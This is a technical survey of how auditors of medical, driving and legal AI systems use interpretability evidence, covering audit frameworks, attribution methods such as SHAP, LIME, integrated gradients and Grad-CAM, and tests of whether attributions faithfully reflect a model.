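# Interpretability evidence in audits of AI systems for medical diagnosis, autonomous navigation and legal analysis

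## What an AI audit is and what it accepts as evidence

In an AI audit, an auditor compares claims about an AI system with evidence and reaches a finding. The practice borrows from financial auditing, where an outside accountant checks a company's financial statements so that investors and lenders can rely on them. Many AI systems are harder to check than a set of accounts. They learn statistical relationships from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, so reading the code does not show why a system made a particular decision.

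An auditor can measure how often an AI system is right and can also look for evidence of how it reached its output, such as a heat map that marks the most influential regions of an X-ray, a change to the input that reverses a decision, a reading of a network's internal activity, or a written rationale. Such material is interpretability evidence when someone offers it to support an audit claim. An explanation can convince an expert and still misdescribe the computation, so the auditor has to test the explanation as well as the system.

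In 2022, Lauren Oakden-Rayner and colleagues published an audit of a fracture detector, a program that looks for broken hips on X-rays of emergency patients. Two hypothetical examples are a driving planner, which chooses a car's path and speed from its sensor data, and a legal research assistant, a language model that answers a lawyer's question and cites cases in support. The makers of these systems might claim that the detector finds fractures as reliably as a radiologist, that the planner yields to pedestrians, and that the cited cases support the assistant's answers.

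### The parts of an audit

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) defines a criterion audit as an evaluation in which an independent outside auditor determines whether an algorithmic system meets the requirements of a normative framework, such as a law or a standard. The auditor works from criteria, which are verifiable or observable conditions, all of which the system must satisfy to comply. Each criterion must allow the auditor to form an unambiguous opinion from evidence they can obtain. Lam and colleagues drew on their experience using the framework to audit hiring software under New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, which requires independent bias audits of such tools.

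An audit criterion requires a claim precise enough to check. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) call a claim verifiable if it is falsifiable and if evidence and arguments can bear on how likely it is to be true. "The planner begins to brake for a pedestrian at a marked crossing in every scenario of this test set" qualifies, while "Our planner is safe" is too vague. They also recommend that AI developers and funders support interpretability research aimed at risk assessment and auditing. One of their starting questions is whether a regulator can trace the steps that led to an accident caused by an autonomous vehicle.

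Lam and colleagues hold that an audit must end in a determination, such as a pass or a fail. A risk or impact assessment can end in something more open, such as a ranked list of possible harms. Interpretability evidence is hard to reconcile with a strict pass or fail. A heat map may support the claim that a detector relies on the bone, but it seldom settles the matter. Auditors who base a finding on such evidence therefore need to state its scope and remaining uncertainty along with the conclusion.

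### Auditors and their access

In an internal audit, the organisation that builds or runs the system checks it, or hires a contractor to do so without firm safeguards against conflicts of interest. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) defends internal audits because an internal team can examine training data and intermediate models that outsiders rarely see, and its findings can stop a product before launch, whereas external auditors tend to arrive after a system has harmed people. Raji and colleagues concede that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they examine, and that their audits can turn into reputation management.

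An external audit is carried out by an independent party. Lam and colleagues consider an auditor independent if it has no contract with the audited organisation or, where that organisation pays the fee, if rigorous safeguards prevent conflicts of interest. In a regulatory audit, the auditor is a government agency, such as the US Food and Drug Administration when it inspects food and drug producers.

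An auditor with black-box access can submit inputs and observe outputs but cannot inspect the model. White-box access adds the code, the weights (the numbers that a network acquires in training) and the internal activations (the values it computes for a given input). Outside auditors often have only black-box access, though *Pragmatic auditing* (Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues, 2024) notes that a certification programme can give an independent auditor access to internal information. According to *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022), white-box audits are rarely possible in medicine because of intellectual property concerns, but an auditor can get most of the same benefit by running the model on new cases. Other researchers dispute the second claim.

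An auditor's access to a system limits the interpretability evidence they can produce. Without the activations, an auditor cannot train a probe, a simple classifier that tests what information the activations contain. They can still change inputs and watch the outputs, or accept the explanations the developer provides. Benbouzid and colleagues distinguish evidence that an organisation discloses, such as its documentation, from evidence that an auditor gains by experiment, and they observe that an auditor who uses disclosed material has to rely on its being correct. If a developer supplies twenty heat maps that are all bright over the hip, the auditor learns what the developer chose to show. Maps that the auditor generates, from X-rays the auditor selected, are test results.

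Lam and colleagues nonetheless have the audited organisation carry out its own assessments, which the auditor then reviews for quality. They expect this to save effort in large audits and to preserve critical distance, since auditors who run the tests may judge their own work too kindly. They grant that direct testing may guard better against rubber-stamping. For explanations, rubber-stamping seems a greater danger than lenient self-judgement, because a reviewer cannot tell whether a persuasive picture reflects the system's computation just by looking at it.

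### The five stages of SMACTR

Raji and colleagues set out a procedure for internal audits called SMACTR (scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection). They illustrate it with an invented consultancy. One of its two clients wants photo booths that take a picture when a customer smiles, and the other wants a tool that screens for child abuse.

During scoping, the auditors establish what the system is for and which principles it has to meet. They write an ethical review and a social impact assessment, but hardly touch the system itself. During mapping, they chart who built what, interview the engineers and begin a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a safety engineering method for listing the foreseeable ways a design could fail. For the smile detector, the list includes customers with autism and customers from cultures with other norms about smiling in photographs.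 For the screening tool, a false alarm may separate a family that could have recovered, and a missed case may leave a child injured or dead.

Artifact collection means gathering the documents needed for testing. These include model cards, which record a model's intended use and performance, and datasheets, which record how a dataset was created and what it contains. According to the smile detector's datasheet, 77.8% of the people in its training photographs are 45 or younger. During testing, the auditors feed the system inputs designed to provoke the failures that the FMEA predicted, and they rate each risk by its likelihood and severity. In the reflection stage, they compare the results with the principles from the scoping stage, agree on a mitigation plan with the engineers and write a summary report. The consultancy might retrain the smile detector on more varied faces and leave the smile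 trigger off until a customer opts in, and it might cancel the screening tool.

SMACTR prescribes no document that explains a model's individual decisions. Raji and colleagues care more about the organisation's choices, and quote advice from Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas to seek explanations of how a model came to be developed as well as of the model itself. The medical version of the framework does include explanations.

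### The medical adaptation

Liu and colleagues keep the five stages but adapt them to clinical work. Scoping now focuses on intended use and intended impact. The fracture detector is intended to find fractures at the top of the thigh bone, after which the hospital admits the patient under an orthopaedic team and books further imaging if necessary. Its intended impact includes quicker surgery and fewer unnecessary scans. Liu and colleagues also divide the tasks between developers, who can change the model, and hospitals, which can only change how they use it.

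In the mapping stage, the auditor traces both the AI system and the clinical pathway around it, looking upstream for conditions that make errors more likely and downstream for their consequences. The auditor then gives each risk a risk priority number, which combines scores for severity, occurrence (how often the failure is likely to happen) and detection (how well existing checks would catch it before it did harm). In the hip fracture audit, severity ranged from 1 (no injury and no need to intervene) to 4 (possible injury or death), and occurrence ranged from 1 (at most once in six months) to 4 (several times a day). The audit left out detection because staff could not easily have caught most of the failures in the existing workflow and the scores would have been much the same.

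Liu and colleagues warn against treating the number as a measure of safety or using it to set a threshold of acceptable risk. It is meant to rank risks, so that auditors know which to examine first and can compare one audit with the next. Their warning is justified because, whether an auditor adds or multiplies the two scores, a potentially fatal failure that happens at most twice a year gets the same number as a trivial one that happens several times a day.

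Auditors use explanations at two stages. During artifact collection, the auditor gathers any existing saliency or attention maps, which mark the parts of an input that seem to have influenced the output most, and any scores for the importance of each feature in a given case. The auditor of the fracture detector obtained the model and its saliency maps for the validation and test images. During testing, explanations help with what Liu and colleagues call exploratory error analysis, in which reviewers examine the false positives and false negatives one at a time. They look for features that the errors share and for errors that no clinician would expect, such as missing an extremely obvious fracture. A saliency map can suggest what caused such an error.

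The auditor still has to test that suggestion. Liu and colleagues write that exploratory tools are "not powerful for risk assessment in isolation". Once reviewers suspect a pattern, someone has to label all the cases that fit it, and the auditor then compares the error rate in that subgroup with the overall rate. In the hip fracture audit, extra labelling confirmed a group of patients for whom the detector failed far more often than average. Small groups and repeated comparisons can produce false patterns, so Liu and colleagues want subgroup results confirmed in a large enough sample. They also include adversarial testing, in which the auditor alters or simulates inputs to explore the worst cases.

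### Why the reasons for a correct output matter

Liu and colleagues reject auditing a system by counting incorrect outputs without examining explanations, since their definition of an algorithmic error includes some correct outputs. They count a correct output as an error if a flawed decision process clearly lies behind it, because this signals a high risk of future errors. They call a tendency to err under particular conditions a failure mode.

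One example is a model that looks for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. Doctors treat the condition by inserting a chest drain, and the model learned to detect the drain. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of sick from healthy, the model scored 0.87 over all patients, 0.94 on images with chest drains and 0.77 on images without them. Many of its correct answers were therefore for patients doctors were already treating, and it did worse on the untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis. The drain is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no valid bearing on the task.

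The same thing could happen on the road or in a law office. A planner that brakes for the painted stripes of a crossing will pass every test there but may hit someone who steps out elsewhere. A legal assistant may produce the right answer from patterns in its training data and then cite a case that played no part in the answer. The lawyer can check the cited case, but the citation is not evidence of how the model reached its answer.

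Detecting a bad reason is harder than defining one. Liu and colleagues list a shortage of reliable explainability methods among the causes of unpredictable errors in medical AI. Measuring the chest drain problem required comparing labelled subgroups, which is possible only after someone has thought to check for drains. Explanations can help to raise that suspicion. Whether they can also help to prove it depends on how faithfully they reflect what the model computed.

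### What "holistic" adds

A holistic audit examines the data, model, interface, users, organisation and monitoring together, because a system can fail in how its parts interact even when each part passes inspection. Benbouzid and colleagues found such a problem in a pilot audit of software that gives engineers recommended settings for a safety component. The program displayed its outputs clearly and ranked them by performance, but it did not convey how uncertain they were. Nobody logged which settings the engineers chose, so nobody knew whether they were simply taking the top of the list, and inspecting the model could not have shown this. The auditors proposed logging the choices and, in dry runs, shuffling the order to see whether engineers still picked the first option. Monitoring extends the audit past launch. Liu and colleagues describe hard stop thresholds, which are minimum levels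 of performance below which a hospital withdraws the system at once.

Audits of this breadth are uncommon. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) reviewed what they call system integration audits, which examine how the parts of an AI system work together and with their surroundings. They gathered 4,259 records, including duplicates, from their own collection and from searches that ended in November 2024, and kept 58 documents. The table gives the share of the 58 that covered each part of a system.

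| Part of the system | Share of the 58 documents |
|---|---|
| Data and inputs | 87.9% |
| Wider social and organisational setting | 77.6% |
| Model | 67.2% |
| Output | 65.5% |
| Deployment environment | 51.7% |
| User interaction | 48.3% |

Davis and colleagues selected these documents because they cover more than the model, yet more than half leave out how users interact with the system. The field as a whole probably does worse. Davis and colleagues cite a count by Rismani and colleagues (2025) in which over 57.3% of measures for responsible AI target the model and only 3% target the full system. They also criticise an audit of melanoma classifiers that was presented as an assessment of systems but reported only model-level measures such as sensitivity.

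Of the 58 documents in the review, 65.5% propose or conceptualise an audit method instead of applying an existing one. Nearly three-quarters take an internal approach, and fewer than 5% refer to an established standard or certification, so most lack the independent auditor and agreed criteria that Lam and colleagues require. Healthcare accounts for 34.5% of the documents and transportation for 5.2% (three documents). The review gives no share for legal work.

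## How attribution methods assign credit to inputs

The saliency maps and feature scores that Liu and colleagues ask auditors to collect are attributions. An attribution gives each input a score for its contribution to one model output. The scores form a short list for a table of patient measurements, while software usually draws the pixel scores for an X-ray as a heat map. Four widely used methods, SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM, calculate the scores differently. They can give conflicting scores for the same prediction even when the software works correctly, so an auditor needs to know what each method measures.

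### Dividing a risk score between two signs

A hypothetical model estimates a patient's risk of dying from an infection. The estimate is 10% for a patient with neither fever nor low oxygen, 20% with fever only, 30% with low oxygen only and 60% with both. The estimate is therefore 50 percentage points higher for a patient with both signs than for a patient with neither, and an attribution method has to divide those 50 points between fever and low oxygen.

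The credit is hard to divide because the two signs interact. Fever alone adds 10 points to the risk, low oxygen alone adds 20, and having both adds another 20. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players, averages what each sign adds over every possible order of adding them. If fever comes first, the risk rises from 10% to 20% and then to 60%, so fever adds 10 points and low oxygen adds 40. If low oxygen comes first, it adds 20 points and fever adds 30. The averages are 20 points for fever and 30 for low oxygen.

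For any number of features, the share of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all features, $S$ is a group of features that excludes $i$, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present. The bracket is the change in output when feature $i$ joins the group. The fraction is the proportion of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. With two features, both fractions are one half.

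*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods by Sarpong and Commey (2026), lists four conditions that only the Shapley value satisfies together. The features' shares of the credit add up to the total, interchangeable features get equal shares, and a feature that never changes the output gets nothing. The fourth condition, linearity, requires that if one model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, each feature's share is the sum of its shares in those two models.

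The first condition is additivity, which researchers also call completeness, efficiency or local accuracy. An auditor can check it with simple arithmetic, but it is a weak test, because a report that gave fever all 50 points and low oxygen none would pass.

### SHAP and missing measurements

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied Shapley values to machine learning under the name SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). The input is a model and one case, and the output is a score for each feature. Most models cannot run with arbitrary measurements missing, so Lundberg and Lee had to define $v(S)$ for a patient about whom only some facts are known. They used the model's average prediction over cases that share those facts:

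$$v(S) = E\,[\,f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\,]$$

SHAP's baseline, the prediction when none of the inputs are known, is the average prediction over all cases. A patient's SHAP scores therefore add up to the difference between the prediction for that patient and the average prediction.

These conditional averages are hard to estimate, so software often fills in missing features with values from other patients, whether or not they fit the patient's known features. This treats the features as independent, which can change how much credit each one gets. For example, a model might read only the oxygen level, in data where low oxygen and fever always occur together. Under the conditional definition, fever gets half the credit even though the model never reads it, because knowing whether a patient has a fever is as good as knowing the oxygen level. If the software fills in missing features independently,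 fever gets no credit.

An auditor who wants to know which inputs a model uses should prefer the independent version here. But it requires running the model on patients with low oxygen and no fever, a combination absent from the data. According to Sarpong and Commey, statisticians disagree about which version to use. Janzing and colleagues recommend the independent version for almost every purpose, while Aas and colleagues object that it can give implausibly large shares to highly correlated features.

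Calculating Shapley values exactly requires considering every possible group of features. Twenty features form more than a million groups, and Sarpong and Commey consider the exact calculation generally infeasible for more than twenty features. Kernel SHAP estimates the values by running the model on a sample of groups and fitting a weighted linear regression, which requires only black-box access. Tree SHAP quickly calculates exact values for models made of decision trees, but it needs access to the structure of the trees.

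### LIME and the neighbourhood of a case

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) approximates a complicated model with a simple one that only has to be accurate near a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, begin by splitting the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels. The software makes many copies of the input with random parts missing, runs the model on each copy and gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. It then fits a linear model to the results, limited to a few parts so that people can read it. The coefficients of that linear model are the attributions. Formally, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

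$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The audited model is $f$, the original case is $x$, and $z$ is an altered copy. The list $z'$ has a one for each part the copy keeps and a zero for each part it doesn't. $D$ measures the distance between the copy and the original, $\sigma$ sets the width of the neighbourhood, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity.

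LIME does not guarantee additivity. In the two-sign example, if the actual patient has a weight of 1, each version with one sign removed has 1/2, and the version with neither sign has 1/4, the best linear fit assigns 23.3 points to fever and 33.3 to low oxygen. These add up to about 57 points, more than the actual 50-point rise in risk, because a linear model cannot reproduce the interaction between the signs. Lundberg and Lee proved that the same kind of regression returns Shapley values if it uses a different set of weights and no penalty for complexity. Kernel SHAP uses those weights.

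LIME can show a great deal about a model without access to its internals. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of the held-out test posts. LIME showed that one prediction relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so the classifier had learned a shortcut that its accuracy score did not reveal.

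In 2016, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction from a model of 1,000 decision trees, using 5,000 altered copies of the input. Explaining a prediction from an image network took about ten minutes. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to the randomness of its samples, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. An auditor can repeat the procedure with fresh samples and check whether the ranking of the input's parts changes.

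More samples will not help if the input is divided into the wrong parts. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro. Removing patches cannot explain the label because the tone covers the whole picture. A driving planner that slows down because the entire camera image is dark would present the same problem.

### Integrated gradients

The gradient of a model's output measures how fast the output changes when an input changes slightly. It takes little computation, but it can miss an input that has already had its full effect. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes a model with one input, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so a plain gradient gives the input no credit even though it raised the output to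 1.

Their remedy was to start from a baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of whatever the model detects, and to accumulate gradients along a straight line from there to the actual input. For input $x$ and baseline $x'$, the integrated gradient of feature $i$ is

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. To apply this to the risk score, let each sign vary smoothly from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), with the risk in percent equal to $10 + 10a + 20b + 20ab$ for fever $a$ and low oxygen $b$. As both signs increase together, fever's gradient rises steadily from 10 to 30 and oxygen's from 20 to 40. The averages are 20 and 30, the same as the Shapley shares.

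The two methods can also give different results. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients give the first number all the credit because it is the smaller one along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values split the credit equally because raising either number alone leaves the output at zero. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

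The fundamental theorem of calculus ensures that integrated gradients add up exactly to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. Software approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of points, usually 20 to 300, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check the total and add points if it is off. This check can catch an inaccurate sum but not a poorly chosen baseline. The method needs a differentiable model and access to its gradients, which usually means white-box access.

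### Grad-CAM

In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) designed a method for convolutional networks, which process images by sliding small filters over them. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing how strongly it responds at each position. Grad-CAM uses the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, where filters tend to respond to parts of objects and the grid still preserves their location.

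Grad-CAM calculates a weight for each feature map and then combines the maps:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

The score for class $c$, such as "fracture", is $y^c$, and $A^k$ is the $k$-th feature map, which has $Z$ positions. The weight $\alpha_k^c$ is the average effect on the score of raising the values in that map. At each position, the maps' values are multiplied by their weights and added, and ReLU sets negative sums to zero. For example, if two maps have weights of 0.5 and −0.2, a position with values of 4 and 1 gets 1.8 and is highlighted. A position with values of 1 and 5 has a sum of −0.5, which ReLU sets to zero, so it is not highlighted.

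The result is a heat map of the regions that count in favour of the class. It omits evidence against the class, and its values do not add up to the model's score. The map is also coarse, because the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used produce a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which software enlarges to cover the image. On an image 224 pixels wide, one cell spans 16 pixels in each direction, so a smooth highlight over a hip may not distinguish a hairline fracture from a label printed beside it. Sarpong and Commey add that averaging the gradients over each feature map can produce a heat map that misrepresents the prediction, and that a later variant, HiResCAM, removes this step.

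Grad-CAM is quick because it takes one forward pass through the network and part of a backward pass. The auditor needs white-box access to the activations and gradients.

| Method | Access | Cost of one explanation | Question it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | Black-box | Many model runs on sampled groups of features | How much does each feature add, averaged over all orders, compared with a reference? |
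| LIME | Black-box | Often thousands of model runs | Which parts best predict the output for altered copies of this case? |
| Integrated gradients | White-box | Usually 20 to 300 gradient calculations | How does the change from the baseline divide among the inputs along a straight path? |
| Grad-CAM | White-box | One forward pass and a partial backward pass | Which image regions support this class? |

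### The choice of baseline

Suppose the reference in the risk example is a patient who already has low oxygen. That patient's risk is 30%, which leaves 30 points of the 60% prediction to explain. The two patients differ only in fever, so fever receives all 30 points and low oxygen receives none. With the earlier reference, fever received 20 points and low oxygen 30, although the model and its prediction were the same.

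Both attributions are correct. The first baseline shows why this patient is at greater risk than someone with neither sign, and the second shows why the patient is at greater risk than others who are short of oxygen. A developer who wanted to play down oxygen's role could choose the second and truthfully report a contribution of zero. Sarpong and Commey therefore argue that anyone who presents a heat map or a ranking should state the assumptions behind it. They also argue that an auditor can learn about the model from a disagreement between two methods only to the extent that the methods share those assumptions.

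For images, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that the model scores near zero and that conveys no signal, such as a black image. They used a black baseline to explain a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease, and the highest scores fell on a few spots that appeared to be lesions. For text, their baseline sets the numbers that represent each word to zero, which matches no real sentence. An auditor of a driving planner could use either the same street with a pedestrian removed or an empty road as the baseline, and the two would give different scores.

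With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives no credit to black pixels, even when their darkness is a symptom that decided the diagnosis. The formula multiplies each gradient by $x_i - x'_i$, which is zero when the pixel and the baseline are both black. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, describe symptoms that consist of something missing. Pneumothorax can appear on an X-ray as a missing lung boundary, and a disease can show up in recordings of pressure in the gullet as the absence of the normal pattern.

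Geiger and colleagues propose a stricter standard for the baseline, which they call semantic missingness. The baseline should be a plausible medical image that closely resembles the patient's own and gives the classifier almost no evidence of disease. A healthy version of the patient's image would meet all three conditions, but normally none exists, so they generated one in two ways. One generator compresses the scan into a short code, adjusts the code until the classifier predicts a healthy patient, and reconstructs an image from it. The other adds noise to the scan and then removes it while steering the result towards a healthy appearance, without using the classifier. Each generated image is a counterfactual, a changed input that makes the model give a different output. It replaces the black image as the baseline, and the formula stays the same.

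Geiger and colleagues compared the resulting maps with regions marked as diseased in three datasets. The table shows the share of attribution that fell outside those regions with the better of the two generated baselines for each dataset.

| Dataset | Black baseline | Generated healthy baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Gullet pressure recordings | 85% | 72% |
| Chest X-rays | 92% | 85% |
| Brain MRI | 65% | 60% |

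The new baselines helped on all three datasets, but most of the attribution still fell outside the marked regions. The comparison also measures plausibility, because a map scores well if it matches the annotations, whether or not the classifier used those regions. Geiger and colleagues tried removing pixels to test reliance more directly, but set the results aside because they could not tell whether the classifier was using information elsewhere in the image or just reacting to unnatural pictures. The first possibility matters to an auditor because a shortcut, such as a chest drain, may lie outside the diseased area.

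A healthy baseline can even hide such a shortcut. If the generator removes the collapsed lung but leaves the drain in place, the drain's pixels are identical in both images and receive zero credit, however much the model relies on them. An auditor can check for this by running the baseline through the model. If the model still gives the supposedly healthy image a high pneumothorax score, the image fails the first condition of semantic missingness, and something in it is driving the score. The generator that uses the classifier is less likely to leave the drain in place, but its images depend on the model under audit.

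### Models readable by construction

A reader who has the published formula for the risk example does not need an attribution method. The risk in percent is 10, plus 10 for fever, 20 for low oxygen, and another 20 if the patient has both. The formula shows this interaction, which the Shapley calculation hides by dividing it equally between the two signs.

*Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI* (Sankaran, 2024) uses the term "glass boxes" for models that can be read directly, such as sparse logistic regressions and decision trees. In a sparse logistic regression, training sets most coefficients to zero, and a one-unit increase in a feature with a remaining coefficient $\beta$ multiplies the odds of the outcome by $e^{\beta}$. In a decision tree, the reader follows a series of yes-or-no questions to the prediction. Both models become harder to read as the regression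 keeps more nonzero coefficients or the tree gets deeper.

Generalised additive models are more flexible. They have the form

$$g\bigl(E[y]\bigr) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{(j,k)} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k)$$

where $g$ converts the expected outcome to a scale on which effects add up. Each $f_j$ is a curve for one feature, which a reader can plot, and each $f_{jk}$ is a surface for a selected pair of features. The model computes its prediction from these curves, so they need no separate test of whether they reflect it. Caruana, in *Intelligible Machine Learning for HealthCare*, says such models are often as accurate as far more complex ones, though he is describing a method he helped to develop. They suit tables of named measurements better than images. A developer could publish a curve for every pixel of an X-ray and nobody would learn anything from it, so auditors of image systems still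 tend to need attributions.

The best-known case for readable models concerns pneumonia, which kills about 10% of patients according to Caruana (2017). In the mid-1990s, researchers compared ways of predicting which patients were at low enough risk to go home with antibiotics and which should be admitted to hospital. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) returned to the problem with additive models in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. As Sankaran recounts, their model scored 0.857 at separating patients who died from those who survived, where 0.5 is chance. It also predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma.

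Pneumonia patients with asthma survived more often because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home could have withheld the treatment that made these patients appear safe. Because asthma had its own visible term in the model, the developers could recognise the problem and remove the term before deployment.

SHAP might have revealed the same problem in an opaque model by giving asthma a negative score, provided someone examined a patient with asthma, but it would not have given the developers a term to delete. In either case, someone with medical knowledge had to recognise that the score was absurd, because the model had reproduced its training data correctly. Deleting the term may not be enough, because the model can pick up the same pattern from inhaler prescriptions if the data record them. An auditor should therefore retest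 the edited model on patients with asthma.

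## How to test whether an attribution reflects the model

An attribution is faithful if it reflects what the model computed, and plausible if it looks right to a human expert. Suppose the fracture detector relies on a label printed beside the hip. A faithful heat map would highlight the label, which would look wrong to a radiologist. A map centred on the hip would look right but mislead the auditor about what the model used. Comparing heat maps with radiologists' markings therefore tests plausibility rather than faithfulness.

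Faithfulness is harder to test because there is no known correct attribution to compare against. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that anyone who already knew which inputs mattered to a model would not need to estimate their importance. Researchers instead damage the model, remove inputs or train a model with a known flaw, then check whether the results are what a faithful attribution would produce.

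### Randomising the weights

A map that explains what a network has learned should change when the learned weights are replaced with random numbers. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomised a trained network's weights layer by layer, from the output back towards the input, and recomputed the map at each stage. Their largest network, an image classifier called Inception v3, went through 17 stages of randomisation. They also randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact.

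They compared each new map with the original using several measures. Spearman rank correlation is 1 if two maps put the pixels in the same order of importance and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The structural similarity index (SSIM) measures how alike two images look and is 1 for identical images.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed as random weights replaced the network's trained ones. Guided Backprop, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Guided Backprop map by a Grad-CAM map. Both produced almost the same map however much of the network was random, so neither could help an auditor find out what a network had learned.

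The result for integrated gradients depended on the measure. In the map for one photograph, the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomization. The rank correlation stayed high when Adebayo and colleagues ignored whether scores were positive or negative, but fell to zero almost immediately when they took the signs into account. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives more weight to brighter pixels, so the map partly reproduces the photograph. Adebayo and colleagues obtained very similar pictures from an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained model.

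They also shuffled the training labels and trained networks to more than 95% accuracy on them, which a network can achieve only by memorising the labels. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed again. Guided Backprop maps changed too, but they still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, so a viewer could have mistaken them for sensible explanations.

Passing this test proves little by itself, because a program that used the weights to seed a random number generator would produce a different map for every network and pass. A failure can also depend on the test images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes a modified test whose images contain several objects, only one of which determines the label. Guided Backprop passed this version. Its maps highlighted the right object for the trained network and looked different for a random one. According to *Investigating sanity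 checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), the outcome also depends on how the tester draws the random weights.

An auditor should therefore run the test on the audited model, with the kind of images that model processes, rather than rely on published results showing that the attribution method passed. Randomising weights takes little compute but requires white-box access. Shuffling labels also requires the training data and retraining the model.

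### Deleting and inserting inputs

If a map ranks pixels correctly, removing the top-ranked ones should quickly lower the model's score. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) turns this into a deletion test. The software records the model's score for the full image, sets a batch of the highest-ranked pixels to black, records the new score, and repeats until the image is entirely black. It then plots the score against the fraction of pixels removed and measures the area under the curve. A smaller area is better.

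Suppose the fracture detector gives an X-ray a score of 0.9. Deleting a quarter of the pixels at a time, starting with those ranked highest in one attribution map, lowers the score to 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and finally 0. The area under the curve of score against fraction of pixels deleted is about 0.24. With another map, the scores are 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and the area is about 0.56, so the first map did better at finding the pixels that support the score.

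The insertion test instead starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a larger area under the curve is better. Both tests need only black-box access, which makes them attractive to outside auditors.

However, the score may fall only because the altered picture looks unnatural, a problem Geiger and colleagues also encountered. Hooker and colleagues measured the size of this effect with a network that classified 76.68% of ordinary test images correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the images was therefore still there, but the original network could not use it.

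Test results also depend on what replaces the deleted pixels. Setting pixels to black does nothing to those that are already black, so the deletion test shares a weakness with integrated gradients when the symptom is a dark area. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) describes insertion tests that blur the starting image in different ways, including one that blurs it segment by segment. Two published insertion scores may therefore not be comparable.

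Deletion and insertion scores also need to come from enough independent cases. *Beyond aggregate scores* (2026) applies both tests to six driver-monitoring models, which judge from a camera image whether a driver's eyes are open or closed. The main comparisons used 500 images that every model had classified correctly, but one version of the insertion score was valid for all six models on only 49 of them. The images came from only five people. Even if one model beat another for all five, the two-sided p-value could be no smaller than 2/32, or 0.0625, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The paper therefore treats its comparisons as exploratory. An auditor who reported the 500 images without mentioning the five people would make the evidence look far stronger than it was.

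### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues dealt with unnatural images by retraining the model, in a test called ROAR (remove and retrain). They computed an attribution for every training and test image, replaced the top-ranked share of pixels with the average colour, trained a new network from scratch on the altered images and measured its accuracy. If the attribution had found the informative pixels, the new network should do badly.

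One test used artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of which carried information about the label. A reversed ranking put the 12 useless features first for removal. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly, which made the worst possible ranking look good. When the model was retrained after features were removed, accuracy held until all 12 useless features were gone.

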